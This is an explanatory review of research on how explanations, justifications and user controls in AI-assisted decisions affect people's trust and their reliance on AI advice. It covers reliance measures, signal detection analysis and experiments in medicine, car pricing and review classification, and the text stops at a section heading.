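# Explanations and user controls in AI decision-making: their effects on trust and reliance

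## What is appropriate reliance, and how is it measured?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the final decision. Doctors work this way when they screen for breast cancer, and so do lenders when they decide on loans. Developers often add either an explanation of how the system reached its advice or a control that lets the user change the advice. They hope that people will then follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether this happens mostly through experiments in which volunteers make a series of small decisions with advice from an AI.

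A person's trust in an AI system can differ from their reliance on it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people decided whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model made by OpenAI. The listings came from a German website and showed photographs, mileage, year of registration and an asking price. Suppose the AI rates a price "Reasonable", but a buyer who thinks highly of the system spots rust in a photograph and marks the car overpriced. That buyer trusts the AI but does not rely on it for this car. Another buyer may be wary of the system but accept its rating because they know little about cars and have no better information.

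Trust is a person's attitude towards an AI system. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), for example, asked participants to rate their agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a scale from 1 to 7. Reliance is what a person does with the AI's advice, whether they follow, change or reject it. An observer can see it in the person's decision. More trust tends to increase reliance, but people's confidence in their own judgement and their sense of the risk also affect reliance.

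Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when the buyer accepts "Reasonable" for an overpriced car. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice. One cause is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the person.

Nobody can fully meet that standard, because some AI errors come with no warning signs. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might learn to spot, from random errors, which follow none. If every error were random, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when the case, or something on the screen, holds a clue that the advice is wrong, and explanations are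 an attempt to supply that clue.

### Kinds of explanation and control

An explanation is any information a system gives to show why the AI gave its answer. A feature attribution scores how much each input, such as a word or a patient's age, counted towards the answer. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, an AI classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and the screen highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its whole rule, such as a scorecard that adds two points for one symptom and one for another.

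Language models have added two more kinds of explanation, written justifications and reasoning traces. A written justification is prose that the model writes to support an answer. Some of the car buyers saw a few lines of justification based on the car's visible condition or its specifications. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that the model produces before its answer, and a product may show it raw or as a summary.

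An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer. With an interpretable model, the explanation is automatically faithful because users see the rule that computes the answer. A feature attribution, a written justification or a reasoning trace can look convincing and still be unfaithful.

Controls differ in what they let the user change. An output adjustment lets the user change the AI's answer after it is given, for instance by raising a sales forecast by 10%. A decision setting changes how the AI decides. For example, a hospital might change the threshold at which a monitor sounds an alarm, or an investor might set how much risk an automated adviser takes. A style setting changes how a chatbot sounds, such as its warmth, and is meant to leave the substance of its answers unchanged.

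### Two measures of reliance

Appropriate reliance can be measured simply by counting how often people end up agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice, but Schemmer and colleagues object that this count mixes reliance with coincidence. For example, a buyer who already thought a price was fair before seeing the AI call it reasonable has agreed with the AI without relying on it.

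Their remedy is to ask for an answer twice. The person decides alone, sees the advice, and may then revise. Each case now has a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer, any of which can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the first answer and the advice coincide, and Schemmer and colleagues leave these out, because nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the same rule. What remains are disagreements, and they yield two measures:

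- Switching: among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person changes to the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance.
- Holding firm: among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer. Their name for it is relative self-reliance.

Both measures run from 0 to 100%, and a perfect judge of advice would score 100% on each. Some studies report failures instead. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, defines over-reliance as the share of initial disagreements with wrong advice in which the person switches to that advice, and under-reliance as the share of initial disagreements with right advice in which the person does not switch.

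Asking people for an answer before they see the advice makes them think first, which may reduce over-reliance, but it may also make them reluctant to change their answer. Schemmer and colleagues accept that their method therefore only approximates behaviour in settings where the advice appears from the start.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it through behaviour. Ten used the simpler count, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that labels all eight combinations by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental. The choice of measure affects the results. For example, if the person and the AI are both wrong and the person stays wrong, the simpler count includes the case as over-reliance, while the measures of Schemmer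 and colleagues exclude it. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people, so most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from people judging things outside their own work.

### Why better accuracy can mislead

An explanation can increase the number of correct decisions even when it also leads people to follow more of an AI's wrong advice. In a made-up example, a person and an AI disagree in 60 cases. The AI is right in 40 of them, and the person's first answer is right in the other 20. Adding an explanation raises the share of the 40 cases in which the person switches to the AI's correct answer from 70% to 85%, but lowers the share of the 20 cases in which the person keeps their own correct answer from 40% to 25%. Correct decisions rise from 36 to 39, while the number of times the person wrongly follows the AI rises from 12 to 15.

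Without the explanation, the person switches correctly in 28 of the 40 cases and holds firm in 8 of the 20, making 36 correct decisions. With it, they switch correctly in 34 and hold firm in 5, making 39. The explanation seems to have helped. We can now swap the case counts and keep the person's rates of switching and holding firm the same.

| Disagreements | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
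|---|---|---|
| AI right in 40, wrong in 20 | 28 + 8 = 36 | 34 + 5 = 39 |
| AI right in 20, wrong in 40 | 14 + 16 = 30 | 17 + 10 = 27 |

The same explanation, with the same effect on the same person, now leads to three fewer correct decisions. The person switched to the AI's answer 15 percentage points more often when it was right, but kept their own answer 15 points less often when it was wrong. The net change in correct decisions is therefore 0.15 times the number of cases where the AI was right, minus 0.15 times the number where it was wrong, which is positive only if the AI was right more often than wrong. Average accuracy can rise merely because people defer more to an AI that is usually right.

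A stricter test is whether the person makes more correct decisions with the AI's advice than the AI makes alone. Schemmer and colleagues show that this requires the person to reject more wrong advice than right advice. In the first row of the table, the person rejects 8 pieces of wrong advice and 12 pieces of right advice. With the explanation, the person rejects 5 pieces of wrong advice and 6 of right advice. Accepting all the advice would give 40 correct decisions, so the explanation brings the person closer to the AI's own score but not above it.

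The car buyers behaved much like this invented person. Mishra and colleagues compared four displays, the simplest of which showed only the AI's overall rating. The most detailed added a rating based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, with a written justification for all three ratings. Participants made the correct decision 61.8% of the time with the simplest display and 66.9% with the most detailed one. With the most detailed display, they followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%).

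The trade-off raised accuracy because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them. If it had been right on only 25%, and people had responded at the same rates, accuracy would have dropped from about 50% to about 46%. The evidence for the rise in following right advice is stronger than the evidence for the drop in overriding wrong advice. Wrong advice came up in only a quarter of the trials, and the differences in overriding across the four displays were not statistically significant. Still, nothing in the data suggests that the richer displays made errors easier to catch, and a participant who accepted every rating would have scored 75%, well above the average under any display.

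Schoeffer and colleagues point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that people who follow an AI's advice more often, even blindly, can raise their expected accuracy without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

### Telling right from wrong, and being readier to say yes

An improved score can therefore result from two different changes in a person. The person may have become better at discrimination, which means telling right advice from wrong, or just more willing to accept any advice. With better discrimination, switching can rise without a loss of holding firm. Greater willingness to accept advice raises switching but lowers holding firm, as in the example.

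Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put numbers on the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. It starts from two rates: *H*, the share of right advice that a person accepts, and *F*, the share of wrong advice that the same person accepts. A function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Discrimination is then

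*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and the general leaning is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A *d′* of zero means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The person leans towards accepting advice if *c* is negative and towards rejecting it if *c* is positive.

In the worked example, *H* rises from 70% to 85% and *F*, which is 100% minus the rate of holding firm, rises from 60% to 75%, so the gap between them stays at ten points. Under the bell-curve model, *d′* rises from 0.27 to 0.36, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance with 60 cases, while *c* moves from −0.39 to −0.86, so nearly all of the change is in readiness.

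People can lean towards accepting or rejecting AI advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. These averages give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63, which means that people distinguished weakly between right and wrong advice and leaned strongly towards rejecting it.

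In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants with one form of AI assistance adopted its suggestion on a set of 122 low-confidence questions 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those rates give a *d′* of about 0.46 and a *c* of about −0.51. The comparison with Berger and colleagues is rough, since the tasks differ and they counted only disagreements. But the two groups seem to have been about equally poor at telling good advice from bad, with Berger and colleagues' participants leaning toward rejecting advice and these participants toward accepting it.

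In the pooled datasets, the AI was right in most disagreements, so people would have gained by agreeing with it more often. In the set of 122 questions, the AI was wrong on 76, so agreeing more often would probably have made people less accurate. Both groups would have benefited from being better able to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

The distinction also shows a weakness in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. These people should presumably have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers apply the case-by-case definition to the same data, they find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people over-relied on the AI. The definition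 classifies each decision by its outcome, so someone who sensibly follows an AI that is right 90% of the time counts as over-relying whenever it is wrong, even if they had no sign of the error.

Guo and colleagues propose defining the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and comparing it with the level an ideally rational person would choose given the same information. They split the shortfall in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The distinction matters to designers because the likely remedies differ. People who misjudge how good the AI is overall may only need to see its accuracy on past cases, whereas people who cannot tell which cases to follow it in need better information about each case, or a stronger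 reason to examine it.

How often people follow an AI reveals very little about how well they use it, because their accuracy also depends on which advice they follow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) considers an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. The person's final accuracy can lie anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The worked example has the same rates before the explanation arrives. The AI is right in 40 of the 60 disagreements, and the person accepts its advice 40 times, 28 times when it is right and 12 times when it is wrong. With 40 acceptances, the person could have got all 60 cases right, or as few as 20.

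### When questionnaires and behaviour part

Questionnaires are much cheaper than experiments with known right answers, and developers often have nothing else. Trust ratings are of some use in predicting behaviour. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues found that participants who reported more trust switched more and held firm less. But the link can be weak. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) measured how close people felt to the AI, using a scale that included questions about trust, and reports correlations of 0.26 with accuracy and 0.22 with over-reliance, where 1 would be a perfect match. People who felt closer to the AI were slightly more accurate and slightly more likely to accept its mistakes, as one would expect if they were more willing to agree with it in general.

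An intervention can also change trust without changing behaviour. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface for researchers who question a language model about scientific papers. The interface breaks the model's answer into claims and matches each one with claims and evidence in the papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists relevant points the answer left out. For comparison, the team built a simpler version that linked sentences to their source passages, as commercial chatbots do.

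The team kept data from 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, most of whom used language models every week or every day. Each participant used both interfaces, one per task. In one task they edited a draft of about 300 words, written by Google's Gemini model, that compared four papers on Mars exploration. In the other they edited a draft defending one of those papers against critical reviewers. After each task they rated their trust in the language model. The team measured reliance by how much of the draft each participant kept, on a scale where 1 means they changed nothing of substance.

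Researchers trusted the model less when PaperTrail showed them the gaps in the evidence. Their average trust was 4.22 with the plain version and 3.68 with PaperTrail, on a scale of 1 to 7, a statistically significant difference. But they edited the model's text about as much with either version. Reliance was 0.73 with the plain version and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference well within chance. With the plain version, researchers who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06.

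Their comments suggest why. The team had asked them to aim for twenty minutes per task, the system was slow, and many found the screen cluttered. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another did not believe everything in the answers but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". Acting on doubt took more work than reporting it on a questionnaire, because it meant checking claims against four technical papers.

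The study detected no effect on reliance, but with 26 participants it could have missed a modest change in editing. It also measured reliance by counting changed words, whether or not the changes improved the text, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not grade the finished drafts. A participant who checked every claim, found the draft sound and left it alone would get the same score as one who left it alone without checking it.

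## Do explanations help people judge advice from conventional AI?

Conventional AI here means predictive models, which take in data about a case and return a class, a score or a diagnosis. In most experiments, an explanation makes people more willing to accept the model's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Their decisions therefore tend to improve when the AI is usually right and get worse when it is often wrong. But some people have followed more good advice without clearly accepting more bad advice, and some experienced doctors have hardly reacted to explanations.

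### How a feature attribution reaches the screen

Most of these experiments used feature attributions, many of which come from two methods. One of them, LIME, uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. To explain why a model classified a hotel review as fake, LIME repeatedly deletes random words from the review and records how the model's answer changes. It then fits a simple formula to these results, with one weight for each word. A large weight means that the word strongly influenced the model's answer.

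SHAP takes the gap between the model's score for one case and its average score, and divides it among the inputs. Suppose a model gives a car an 80% chance of being worth more than $15,000, against 50% for the average car. SHAP might credit 20 of the extra 30 points to low mileage and 15 to a recent year of registration, and subtract 5 for the brand.

Users usually see colours or bars instead of a list of weights. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the display showed whether each highlighted word pointed towards "fake" or "genuine" and how strongly, on a three-level scale. For medical images, software often lays a heat map over the regions that most influenced the AI's output.

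Both methods only approximate the model, so an attribution can be unfaithful. Even a faithful attribution only shows which words influenced the model's output. The reader still has to decide whether those words are good evidence that a review is fake, and few people know how fake reviews differ from real ones.

### Early gains, and a catch

Early experiments were encouraging. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight in which explanations had improved the results of people working with an AI. In every one of them, the AI would have done better still without the people. Four of the eight give the flavour:

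| Task | People alone | People with explained advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Predicting nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, they can raise their scores just by agreeing with it more often. Experiments with such an AI therefore cannot show whether explanations help people catch its mistakes.

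The house-price figures come from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021). Over several experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, with its weight for each feature, and others saw only its estimate. People who saw a two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow them more closely. Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much to take in.

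Bansal and colleagues wanted a test that people could not pass by simply agreeing with the AI, so they picked cases on which it was about as accurate as the 1,626 online workers they recruited. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, and the AI was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in the US law school entrance exam, on which the AI scored 65% and people in a pilot had scored 67%. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a sentence or two of argument for the logic questions.

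People working with AI did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve the results on any of them. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's advice with a confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer reached 88%.

This flat average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided and so learned to be wary.

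Better explanations did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate than a confidence score alone. In one version, used on the beer reviews, a researcher picked out convincing phrases by hand, and the screen also showed reasons for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Of the participants who saw this version, 70% called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. On the logic questions, 63% called the help useful with a similar version and 45% with only a confidence score.

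### A result in favour of explanations

The results were more favorable to explanations in an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. Each of the 200 participants judged 16 hotel reviews before and after seeing the AI's advice, and half of the participants also saw highlighted words as an explanation. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them.

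Participants who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 29.6% of the time without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Participants who started with the right answer kept it 71.9% of the time without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference well within chance. The measure of discrimination from the previous section, *d′*, rose from 0.04 to 0.23, or from no ability to tell good advice from bad to a slight one. Average trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

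Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlights did more than make people agree, because simply agreeing more would also have made them hold firm less often. The data are too imprecise to settle this. Their test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in holding firm from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so the loss could be as large as the nine-point gain in switching. People also did not score significantly higher with the advice than they had alone, with or without highlights.

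### The accuracy at which gain and harm cancel

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured both the benefit and the harm of explanations in one large experiment. The experiment is a borderline case of conventional AI because the advice came from GPT-4o, a language model, which explained it in paragraphs of medical reasoning. But the task, picking one of a fixed set of options, is typical for a predictive model.

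The participants were 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan. Each read 15 written cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each case, they divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw the AI's recommendation and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw the AI's reasoning. Accuracy here means the share of points a student placed on the right drug.

Explanations raised people's accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right in about 73% of cases, explanations raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points.

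A less accurate AI would have turned that gain into a loss. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, gain and loss cancel when

6.3 × *p* = 4.9 × (1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 4.9 / 11.2, or about 44%. The estimate is loose, because the extremes of the two confidence intervals would put the break-even point anywhere from 19% to 62%. It also assumes that students would respond to a worse AI in the same way, and that all errors matter equally. If an error that an explanation causes counted twice as much as one that it prevents, the AI would have to be right about 61% of the time.

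The 44% figure also makes explanations look slightly better than they are, because students did so badly on the questions the AI got wrong that their accuracy had little room to fall. Sorting the cases by the student's first answer shows the effect of explanations more clearly.

| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
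| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations raised switching (the first row) and lowered holding firm (the second row) by about 14 points each, much as they did for the invented person in the previous section. So when only the student or only the AI was right, explanations helped overall only if the AI was the one that was right in more than about 51% of those cases. Explanations seem to have made the students more willing to agree with the AI but hardly any better at judging it.

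Khanna and colleagues also tested the effect of showing the AI's uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. The researchers conclude that probabilities made the harm worse. But without explanations, students who saw probabilities scored higher in these cases, and they still did with explanations (11.6% compared with 7.3%).

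One response would be to show explanations selectively. The researchers estimate that explaining every recommendation achieves 52% of the benefit of an ideal policy, while explaining only those in which the AI is most confident would achieve 70%. They calculated these figures from the experiment's data and have not tried the selective policy on new students.

Explanations have both helped and misled radiologists, too. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), radiologists judged images with help from a model that was right in half of the test cases. When the model was right, their accuracy rose with the amount of explanation, but explanations could also lead them to accept its mistakes. Scores for visual attributes alone made little difference.

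Not every experiment finds this pattern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both times. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The statistical test found no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right, but the margin of error was wide enough that a sizeable difference remains possible.

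Questionnaire evidence can also make the harm look more certain than it is. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Their model was 98% accurate, so they altered its inputs until half its advice was wrong. About half the participants saw SHAP scores for a few features of each car. The researchers conclude that explanations make an AI seem more transparent, which raises trust in its competence and shifts responsibility onto it. They also conclude that both changes lead people to abandon right answers for wrong ones.

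Participants' behaviour gives that account only weak support. Seeing explanations correlated at 0.11 with the number of right answers a person gave up and at 0.04 with the number of wrong answers they corrected. With 200 people, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The strong links in the analysis are between what people did during the task and what they reported afterwards. Trust was not randomly assigned, so some people may have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed its advice.

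### Doctors who seldom change their minds

The harm that Khanna and colleagues found depends on people being open to persuasion, and practising clinicians often are not. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed four studies in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 decisions about MRI scans, heart traces (ECGs), spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos. In all four, the clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Overall, they changed it after only about 8% of the recommendations, and they erred more often by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

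Only the MRI and ECG studies compared advice with and without explanations. In the MRI study, half of the 120 scans came with heat maps. Clinicians agreed with the AI less often when they saw a map, and were wrong more often when they did agree. When specialists agreed with the AI, they were wrong 15% of the time with maps and 7% without. For sub-specialists, who had narrower expertise, the rates were 10% and 7%. The maps may not explain the whole difference, since the scans that came with them could have been harder or the AI less accurate on those scans.

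The ECG study, with 21 participants, showed the explanation in a separate step after the AI's advice. Novices changed their diagnosis in 25% of cases after seeing the advice alone and in 5% after reading the explanation. For experts, the figures were 6% and 2%. Campagner and colleagues take this as a sign that advice without explanations had more influence. The order probably accounts for part of the gap, because participants who were easily swayed by the advice had already switched. A cardiologist had also written the explanations so that 40% of them were incorrect or partly irrelevant, which gave participants good reason to ignore them.

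Experience can help people resist convincing explanations of bad advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave lay people and primary-care doctors an AI's diagnoses of skin conditions, with explanations from a language model. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lay people's largest improvement when the AI was right (about 13%) and largest decline when it was wrong (about 21%) both came with explanations. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. But both groups did worse on the AI's mistakes if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

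Knowledge gave less protection to the medical students in Wuhan. Khanna and colleagues identified a group of students who were competent but unsure of themselves. Explanations helped this group by 3.6 points when the AI was right and hurt it by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. Knowing the right answer evidently did not help much if a fluent argument could make the student doubt it.

Explanations can fail to help even when they expose a flaw in the model, which is when they should be most useful. The University of Michigan describes an experiment in which clinicians' diagnoses became markedly less accurate when they worked with deliberately biased models. The explanations showed that the models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

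### Right advice with a wrong explanation

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Don't Be Fooled*, in which 160 people sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's advice was always correct. One group worked alone, one saw only the advice, one saw the advice with a correct explanation, and one saw it with an incorrect explanation. The incorrect explanations pointed to features that were visible in the photograph but did not fit the style the AI had named. Everyone then took a test without the AI.

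| Group | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy in later test | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

(The first group had no AI at any stage, so its first figure is for the same task done alone.)

While participants had the AI's help, those given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than those given correct ones, but not significantly worse than those given none. The harm to learning was clearer. When Spitzer and colleagues asked participants to describe each style in their own words, those who had read incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than those who had seen only the advice. In the later test, the difference between those given correct and incorrect explanations could be due to chance.

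Participants who saw incorrect explanations had reason to be suspicious, since the explanations did not match the advice. Most still accepted the advice, which was correct. Their trust in the AI averaged 47%, compared with 49% among people who read correct explanations and 45% among those who saw none. The mismatch seems to have had little effect on their trust.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with AI advice, accompanied by text explanations, visual explanations, both or neither. Explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the advice. Performance suffered when right advice came with an inaccurate explanation. It also suffered when wrong advice came with an accurate explanation, which misled people into agreeing with the AI. Text explanations in particular led to over-reliance.

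An explanation can therefore help people judge advice only if right answers tend to come with better explanations than wrong ones. People can then take a poor explanation as a warning. In their model of the medical students, Khanna and colleagues assume that the AI's arguments are equally good for right and wrong drugs. On that assumption, a student who treats a good argument as a sign of a right answer will become more confident in the wrong drugs as well as the right ones.

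*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

### Averages across studies, and the role of feedback

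The largest synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers human-AI combinations in general. It pooled 74 studies that reported how people, an AI and the two together performed on the same task. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It outperformed both where people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. Explanations had no detectable effect on whether the combination outperformed both.

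This is the stricter test from the previous section, and it can hide a benefit. With explained advice, for instance, people spotted fake reviews far better than they did alone, but the combination counts as a failure because the AI alone scored higher still. A null result on this measure does not mean that explanations never improve on advice without them.

Results on reliance are mixed. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated five earlier experiments that measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Attributions for individual cases improved reliance in two of them, worsened it in two and made no difference in one.

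The gains in accuracy mostly come from tasks on which the AI was more accurate than its users or the users were ignoring too much of its advice. The medical students in Wuhan averaged 61.7% in a test before the experiment, compared with 73.4% for the AI. Schemmer and colleagues' participants had been rejecting about 70% of the AI's corrections. In both settings, people had more to gain from accepting advice than from doubting it. The book reviews are an exception because the highlights there helped people deal with the AI's mistakes, though most people could recognise those mistakes themselves. Explanations may help more widely if they make advice easier to check.

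Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) propose another condition, human learning, in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, a response to Vaccaro and colleagues. They reexamined the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants learned the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the studies included an experimental condition with such feedback. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no way of finding out when the AI had been wrong.

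The results with explanations looked very different depending on whether there was also feedback. With explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% credible interval, 0.48 to 0.11 worse). With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, but the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better, so they may not have outperformed the better one alone. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

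The idea is plausible because someone who sees both the AI's reasons and the right answer can gradually learn which kinds of reason go with mistakes. But the evidence comes from comparing separate studies, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. None of the 74 studies tested the same task with and without feedback.

The experiment by Bansal and colleagues partly tests the feedback account, because participants learned after every case whether they had been right. They outperformed both the AI and people working alone, as the account predicts. But people who saw only a confidence score did just as well as people who saw explanations, so feedback was not enough to make explanations worth adding on those tasks.

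## Do written justifications from language models improve decisions?

A written justification usually makes people more willing to accept a language model's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. The car buyers and the medical students in Wuhan tended to respond this way, and their average accuracy rose because the AI was right about three-quarters of the time. In other experiments, accuracy did not change. The clearest exception to this pattern of acceptance is a small experiment with logic questions, where justifications helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones.

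### How a justification differs from a feature attribution

Software computes feature attributions from a model's behaviour, so the scores have at least a rough connection to what drives the answer. A language model writes a justification by adding one likely word after another. The text has to fit the answer, but it need not draw on what produced it. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes such justifications as plausible narratives, not as insights into the model's workings.

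Even someone who has never seen a language model can write a justification for its answer. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed some participants ChatGPT-5's answers to logic questions next to explanations based on a published test-preparation guide. Those explanations were about the questions and had no connection to the model.

Suppose a model labels a hotel review as fake. A feature attribution might highlight the words "amazing" and "husband" and leave the reader to work out why they matter. A written justification would give a reason, perhaps that the review praises the hotel in general terms and never mentions a room, a street or a member of staff. The justification is much easier to follow, but it would sound just as convincing if the label were wrong.

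Chatbots usually justify their answers even when the user has not asked them to. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this comes from training. Developers often tune language models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones.

### Justifications, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants treated contradictions in a response as a warning sign and looked for sources to check its details.

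The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. The team had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The responses varied in whether they were right, whether they included a justification, and whether they included links to sources. Every participant saw all the combinations.

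Justifications made participants rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. This difference did not appear in participants' own ratings. Both justifications and sources made them more confident, led them to rate the answer as better justified, and made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

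When a justification contradicted itself, participants accepted fewer wrong answers than when it was consistent or when there was no justification. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that occurred naturally in the models' responses rather than assigning them at random, so the questions that produced them may have differed in other ways. The finding is plausible because readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. But this helps only when a wrong answer comes with a contradictory justification, which will happen less often with models that write more consistently.

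### Does persuasive wording matter?

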